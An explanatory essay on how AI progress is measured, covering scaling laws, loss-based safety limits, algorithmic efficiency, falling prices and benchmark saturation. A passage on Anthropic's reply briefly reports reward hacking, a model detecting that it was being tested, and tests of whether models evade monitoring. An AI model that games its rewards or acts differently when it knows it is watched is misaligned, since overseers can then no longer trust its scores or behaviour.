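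Steady progress can require huge increases in computing power, as it has in weather forecasting. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes eight times as much computation. The US weather agency increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. From 1972 to 2017, the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

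The evidence is weaker for proteins and oil. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough detail to estimate computing power. The oil result comes from one company, after Thompson and colleagues dropped two others for lack of data and a third whose records looked unreliable. They also had to correct for oil becoming harder to find as companies use up the easy sites.

They argue that computing power caused the improvements, because engineers in these fields run experiments before they buy bigger machines. The US weather agency, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. Such tests show that more computing power helps, but not that it accounts for as much of the improvement as the fitted lines suggest.

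Power laws, in which performance changes in proportion to computing power raised to some exponent, fit about as well as the straight lines. The exponent means little for Elo ratings, which have no true zero. Forecast error does have a true zero, and an exponent of about 0.036 means that doubling the computing power reduces the error by 2.4 percent. Language models follow a similar rule.

### How language models improve with compute

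A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss over those two tokens is their average, 1.39.

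Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, to see how loss depends on scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when developers choose the best model size for their budget and have enough data, loss follows a power law:

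loss = (constant / compute)^0.05

Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4 percent. Ten times as much compute reduces it by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Those 20 doublings would take almost nine years at the recent growth rate of training compute and 40 years at the pace of Moore's law.

Kaplan and colleagues knew this trend had to end. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible because most sentences could continue in more than one way. They estimated, very roughly, that their formula would break down at or before 10^24 operations. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as many.

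### What later research changed

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the 2020 results in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. With ten times as much compute, the 2020 results called for a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

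Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks.

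They also added a floor to the formula, representing the loss of a perfect predictor. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, they estimated:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the compute and splitting the increase equally between parameters and text would lower the loss to 1.91. This is a reduction of 1.3 percent measured from zero, or 10 percent measured from the floor of 1.69, because the part above the floor would fall from 0.247 to 0.222.

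No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because half of that is well below the floor of 1.69. According to the formula, halving the part above the floor would take about a hundred times as much compute, rather than a million times.

These numbers apply to models of that period and shouldn't be extrapolated too far. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on training runs larger than the ones used to fit it and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Scaling laws also describe the effect of adding compute while methods stay the same, but better methods can lower the loss without more compute.

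### Why loss is not a measure of ability

Anyone who measures the loss of the same model on the same text will get the same number. Loss also measures compression, because a program that predicts text well can compress it. A loss of 1.39 means that the compressed text takes up two bits per token. Halving the loss would halve the size of the compressed file, so ratios of loss are meaningful.

These ratios compare file sizes, though, and are a poor measure of what a model can do. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have nothing to do with whether a model can find a bug or prove a theorem. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, much as smooth economic growth does not reveal which inventions are behind it.

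Figures that OpenAI published on November 22, 2026 show how large those hidden changes can be. The company measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code, before the later stages of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76, or 23 percent less, for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Nobody could have predicted from these numbers that the second model would do original mathematics.

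### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by its loss

OpenAI released the figures in support of a safety proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models' behavior well enough.

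OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast, according to Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. By this measure, OpenAI made almost no progress in those years, although its products improved greatly.

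thezvi also raised doubts about the data. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admitted that its sample of code was small.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued against basing limits on loss, but called it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The detailed figures here come from a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

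Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's far lower numbers therefore don't mean that its models are better than OpenAI's.

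Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding and science problems, and training reinforces whatever scored well. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

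| Model | Loss, on the company's own data | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

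OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it, so a limit on loss alone could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

In an independent study, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of the effect for open-weight models, which anyone can download. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained versions of 19 such models and estimated that, at constant perplexity, the index rises by 6.9 points a year. That is about half the rate (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov was unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies, but if it is, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. He also found that measuring perplexity on code rather than other text made little difference,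 which partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that newer models look better on code because companies train them on more of it.

Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer who wanted to stay under a limit could change the end of the pretraining schedule or use a different training objective, so that the measured loss looks worse while the finished product works just as well. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look weaker on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

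Kaplan's last objection is that a limit would push companies toward smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a scoring mistake in one can train a model to earn points without doing the task. In an automated test for bad behavior, where lower scores are better, four recent Claude models scored from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. He concedes that stronger pretrained models might do more reasoning that nobody can read, but he expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

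Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also measure the finished model with a capability index, test whether it can evade monitoring, and record how much AI speeds up AI research and how closely people supervise that work. He also wants outside evaluators to have access to unreleased models, and companies to wait some days before using a new model in their own research.

A more capable model also doesn't always take more compute to train. According to the post, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. California and New York use that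 number in their AI safety laws to decide which models count as frontier models.

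## Falling compute and falling prices for a fixed level of performance

Researchers can avoid the question of how to measure ability by holding it constant. They choose a score on some test, find the least compute or money needed to reach it at different dates, and calculate how fast that amount falls. Most estimates put the fall in training compute at between two- and sixfold a year, and the fall in the price of using a trained model at between five- and thirteenfold a year. Moore's law corresponds to a 1.4-fold improvement a year. The AI estimates vary widely depending on the score researchers choose and the models they compare.

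### What halves and what doubles

The resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance can be measured in training compute, model parameters, or money. All three have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one of them has halved. Suppose a model needed 1,000 units of compute to score 70 percent on a test, and a model built a year later needed 500 to get the same score. The compute requirement has halved, so algorithmic efficiency has doubled. This kind of doubling time describes how fast the resources needed for an existing ability fall, and it leaves out any improvement in the best models.

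Developers can improve performance by putting the saving into a larger training run. Doubling efficiency then lowers a language model's loss by only a few percent, the same as doubling compute.

Researchers usually call such gains algorithmic progress. Epoch AI considers the name a bit of a misnomer, since the gains can come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

### The first estimates

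In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked the compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. This is simple to measure, because any training experiment produces a curve of accuracy against compute, and the researcher only has to read off where the curve reaches the target accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

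Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper. Hernandez and Brown stressed that the two gains multiply. If hardware prices kept pace with Moore's law, training a system as good as AlexNet became almost 500 times cheaper.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance on ImageNet halves every 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency growing between 1.4-fold a year, the pace of Moore's law, and eightfold a year.

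Anson Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate for language models in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to results from 231 models and attributed any improvement not explained by growth in model size and training data to better methods. According to the same 2026 paper, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over about a decade, this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain.

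Newer models had better methods and also used far more compute, so this approach, unlike Hernandez and Brown's, makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

### Current estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two causes. They combined many benchmarks into one capability score, then compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Each generation has four models of different sizes built with the same methods, so differences within a generation show the effect of extra compute. Capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

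At the frontier, capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, of which better methods accounted for 0.297. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency means that the compute requirement halves every 4.6 months. But with no increase in compute, a year of such progress raises ability by only about 0.3 points on this scale, roughly half the distance between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

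The estimate is fragile because the effect of compute, 0.168, is in the denominator of an exponent. The first two generations of Llama models give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it. Their range, which includes it, runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

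*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a similar comparison within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found about 3.5-fold a year. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives far higher figures. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved capability level falls. For each of many capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights he chose by judgment, gives 60-fold a year, while the median of the same slopes gives 16-fold.

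| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| 2024 study of 231 language models | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Scher, median | 16 | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | 60 | 2 months |

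Some of the apparent agreement in the middle of this range is accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures that imply halving times of six to eight months. One is Epoch AI's figure for training compute, and another is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. The third comes from a study of the prices of finished models, not training compute.

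Developers also differ widely in efficiency, which a single rate does not show. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates methods shared across the industry from those that belong to one developer. It finds that the compute developers needed for the same capability varied by up to 61-fold. Shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while the compute of frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold. The paper attributes most progress at the frontier to compute and finds that better methods mattered most for smaller models below the frontier.

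### Why larger training runs gain more

All these yearly rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

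Most of the changes each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual reductions multiplied to 21.7-fold, but combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold reduction because the effects of several changes partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000-fold was almost 300 times larger.

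Researchers found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

The reason is a difference in exponents. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute^(−a) with the old design and compute^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. If C is the compute the old design needs for some loss, then the new design saves a factor of:

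saving = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

The exponent is positive, so the saving increases with compute, C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. If the saving follows a power law between those points, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year will record a 54 percent efficiency gain every year, even if nobody invents anything further.

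Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training runs of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which means doubling every 11 months. For a run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years.

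A yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the researcher also states the size of the training run. The rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of growing transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. The efficiency of the series grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but 0 percent when measured against ordinary transformers, because the saving over those is always twofold.

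This also makes it wrong to multiply fivefold growth in compute by sixfold growth in efficiency as though the two were independent. If efficiency rises partly because training runs get larger, a slowdown in spending would slow both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favored large runs but offers another explanation, that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because their budgets were growing. With flat budgets, they might have found methods suited to small runs instead, and progress would have slowed less than the LSTM comparison suggests.

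The exact multipliers from these experiments are uncertain. The largest model had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the 352-fold figure depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond it. Nobody has tuned LSTMs for large runs as carefully as transformers, so their disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The dependence on scale is better established than any particular multiplier. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the data to test for it in their own sixfold estimate.

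### Fewer parameters: the "densing law"

The number of parameters largely determines how much memory and computation a model needs each time someone uses it. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance falls. They trained a series of small reference models to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to reach any given score. A model's capability density is the estimate for its score divided by its actual number of parameters. If a model with 3 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2.

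Among 29 open-weight models, scored on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM matched or beat Mistral-7B about four months after that model's release, with 2.4 billion parameters, or 35 percent as many.

Part of this gain comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues calculated every model's effective size by assuming that the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, regardless of how many the model itself was trained on. A developer can therefore raise density by training a small model on more text. According to the Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 44 billion trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model therefore has a density of about 6, equal to almost nine months of growth under the densing law, without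 any new method. It is cheaper to run than the larger model, but training it takes ten times as much compute as training it on 1 trillion tokens would.

Xiao and colleagues noted that the rate depends on the benchmarks, and later evidence shows a large difference between factual and reasoning benchmarks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026 on factual questions. Accuracy at a constant model size rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 15 points a year if density had doubled on schedule. According to the paper, density did increase on reasoning benchmarks, because developers have learned to get more reasoning out of each parameter, but storing a fact still takes about as many parameters as before.

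### What a fixed score costs

For customers, the relevant cost is the price of using a finished model. In an early study, Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest price per million tokens at which any model matched them. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. At the slowest rate it halved every 3.8 months, and at the fastest every 5 weeks. Epoch AI warned that the steepest falls had all happened in the most recent year and might not last.

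In one especially popular comparison, Stanford University's annual AI Index report wrote in 2025 that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had fallen more than 280-fold in two years. That is consistent with two prices in Epoch AI's data, $20 for GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and $0.07 for a small Gemini model in October 2024. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns against comparing the 280-fold figure with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, because the latter measures training compute rather than price.

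The price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model used. In data from April 2024 to November 2025, among models that offered the best combination of price and score, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, an exam with PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

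On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90 percent interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall. The decline also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the best-scoring group of models got 31 times cheaper a year, and the weakest group only 1.7 times. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model at the time rose.

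The most recent large study puts the average near the top of that range. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize Epoch AI's analysis of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of achieving a given score fell 13-fold a year on average, halving every 3.2 months. The annual decline was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. By their comparison, the average decline is six times as fast as the decline in the cost of computing.

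The cost of reaching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year in the period after a model first reached it, but two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors arrive. Altman's rule of a tenfold fall each year is therefore a fair average, but a poor guide to the price of a particular ability at a particular time.

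Market prices for tokens have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into tiers and found that prices halved every 13 months for the economy tier and every 19 months for the middle tier. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price companies paid per token fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, a rate that would halve the price about every eight months. These figures do not hold quality constant. An economy model of 2026 is much better than one of 2023, so its buyers got a better product as well as a lower price. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) points out that there is also no single market price to track.

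### One test, two halving times

In Epoch AI's data, the measured fall in price depends heavily on the chosen score. Two of its thresholds on GPQA Diamond are 33 percent, which GPT-4 scored at its release, and 53 percent, which GPT-4o scored 14 months later. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 was the cheapest model per million tokens at both thresholds.

| | Score of 33 percent | Score of 53 percent |
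|---|---|---|
| First model | GPT-4, March 2023, $37.50 | GPT-4o, May 2024, $7.50 |
| Last model | Phi 4, December 2024, $0.12 | Phi 4, December 2024, $0.12 |
| Total fall | 312-fold | 62-fold |
| Time | 21 months | 7 months |
| Number of halvings | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Halving time | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| Fall per year | 27-fold | about 1,200-fold |

At the higher threshold, the price halves in half the time, and the factor by which it falls each year is more than 40 times as large. Epoch AI fitted lines through all the intermediate prices and still found a difference, with prices falling about 40-fold a year for one threshold and 870-fold for the other.

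The contrast is even sharper from May to December 2024. The price of a 53 percent score fell 62-fold, while the price of a 33 percent score hardly changed because Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had already passed that threshold for $0.13 in May. An analyst using the same test and models could therefore find that AI prices were nearly flat or falling rapidly, depending on the score chosen.

Both thresholds are arbitrary. A score of 33 percent is only 8 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a cheap model was bound to reach it soon. The 53 percent series starts with a premium product and covers only the period when prices fall fastest. An average over many scores, such as Roodman and Bye's, is less arbitrary, but it still depends on how many of those scores are new.

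### Hardware, algorithms, competition and subsidy

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because models need less computation, or because sellers accept a smaller profit. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by looking at open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight ones, and they attributed the difference to growing competition. They then divided the remaining decline by the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30 percent a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

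| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The factors in the last three rows multiply to give the total in the first. In the full sample, the price of a given score fell much faster in mathematics than in science, but almost all of that difference disappears among open-weight models. The remainder, attributed to algorithms, is close to threefold a year on both tests, though the 90 percent intervals run from about 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold. Together, better algorithms and hardware made a given score about 4.6 times cheaper each year, which is a halving every five and a half months. This is the fairest figure to compare with Moore's law because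 it excludes changes in profit margins, and it is still more than four times as fast as Moore's law.

Subsidies are harder to remove from the price trend. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may not reflect cheaper technology. This objection holds only if subsidies have grown as a share of costs. A company that always charged half its costs would show the same halving time as one that always charged the full amount. Using prices for open-weight models reduces the problem somewhat, because a hosting company with many rivals and no model of its own to promote has less reason to sell at a loss. But Gundlach and colleagues observed prices, not costs, so they could not rule out subsidies.

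### Models built for the test, and models that copy

Tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score can exaggerate price declines when a cheap model does unusually well on that one test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 67 percent in March 2023 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Three months later, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71 percent at less than one-eleventh of the price. On MMLU, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, and eight months after GPT-4's release the cheapest model to match it still cost $15 per million tokens, down from $37.50. Either the cheaper model had become better at HumanEval in particular or the two scores came from different test conditions. In both cases, the 11-fold fall is weak evidence of how much the price of GPT-4's abilities fell in general.

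Gundlach and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. When they included models that were not the best value for money on a given test, the estimated yearly fall in price was 3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold for science, and 7-fold instead of 11.7-fold for mathematics. They think many of the added models were designed for other purposes, such as speed.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model's training compute then looks very low because it excludes the compute used to train the large model. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their estimate for this reason. An estimate of catch-up progress that includes them partly measures how easily developers can imitate leading models.

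It is unclear how much distillation, or training one model to imitate another, has contributed to these trends. Gundlach and colleagues name it as a possible reason why prices fall fastest for high scores. But Xiao and colleagues found that shrinking a model by distillation or by pruning (deleting some of its parameters) usually gave it a lower density than the original. Imitation alone may therefore not explain the densing law. For a customer, a cheap copy is as useful as a cheap original with the same abilities. But someone must first pay for the expensive model being copied, so the copy's low cost does not predict how cheaply developers will reach a level that no model has reached yet.

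## Why benchmark scores do not show how many times better a model is

Trends in price and compute show how much money or compute it takes to reach a fixed score. To measure how fast ability itself is growing, people usually plot scores over time instead. But a model that scores 80 percent is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 40 percent. An analyst can conclude from the same scores that progress is slowing down, holding steady or speeding up.

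### One series of scores, several rates of progress

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 50, 66.7, 80 and 88.9 percent on the same test.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success | Log-odds | Error rate | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 2 | 0.69 | 33.3% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 13.3 | 4 | 1.39 | 20% | 40% |
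| 4 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 8 | 2.08 | 11.1% | 44% |

Measured in percentage points, progress slows, and the last gain is about half the first. But progress seems to speed up when measured by the share of remaining errors that models eliminate each year, which rises from a third to two-fifths and then to 44 percent.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that scores 80 percent succeeds four times for every failure, so its odds are 4. In this series the odds double every year. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds:

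log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of success. Doubling the odds every year is the same as adding 0.69 to the log-odds every year, so the log-odds form a straight line on a chart.

Every column is calculated from the scores alone, so further test results could not show that any one of them is the right measure of ability. An analyst has to choose using something outside the test, such as what the model is for. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. Nearly all of the autopilot's value may come from removing the last fraction of a percent of errors, while the scientific system would be enormously valuable even if it rarely succeeded.

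The test designer's choice of questions also affects the shape of the curve. Suppose three models can each solve every problem up to some level of difficulty, and each is one level above the last. If a 100-question test has 40 questions at the second model's level and 10 at the third's, the score rises by 40 points and then by 10. If the designer swaps those numbers, the same models gain 10 points and then 40. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, compares scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror for this reason. On FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more problems. It may have improved at mathematics in general or learned one skill that all 60 required.

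### Floors, ceilings and saturation

On many tests, a model can score above zero by guessing. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives MMLU scores of 32.4 percent for GPT-2 and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. GPT-3's score is 1.4 times GPT-2's, but its margin over guessing is 2.6 times as large.

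Tests can also have a ceiling below 100 percent. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score a model can honestly reach at around 93 percent. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. The error rate fell from 13.6 to 9.8 percent, a reduction of 28 percent. But if both models missed every faulty question, their avoidable errors fell from 7.1 to 3.3 percent of all questions, a reduction of more than half. When scores approach the ceiling, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on how many questions are faulty, and few benchmarks have a reliable count.

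From 2024 on, the leading models all scored between 88 and 93 percent on MMLU, close enough that the differences could be chance, and companies stopped reporting the results. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the maximum to be told apart.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

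saturation index = e^(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 if the gap is large. The study found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to be sure.

The figure of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. Scores of 92 and 90 percent on a test with 10,000 questions would normally count as clearly different. But they used the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats the test as if it had 100 questions and gives an index of 0.78, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the index would be almost zero. When they repeated the analysis with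 the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks was similar, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category out of five. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than their estimate of how many have saturated.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard test of whether AI can fix real software. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a reported problem from one of 12 open-source projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it, and succeeds only if every test passes. Before the release, engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version, with three engineers on each task, to remove the flawed ones.

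In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. The odds of success rose from 3.0 to 4.2, a rate at which they would double in a year, even though the gain was only six percentage points. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

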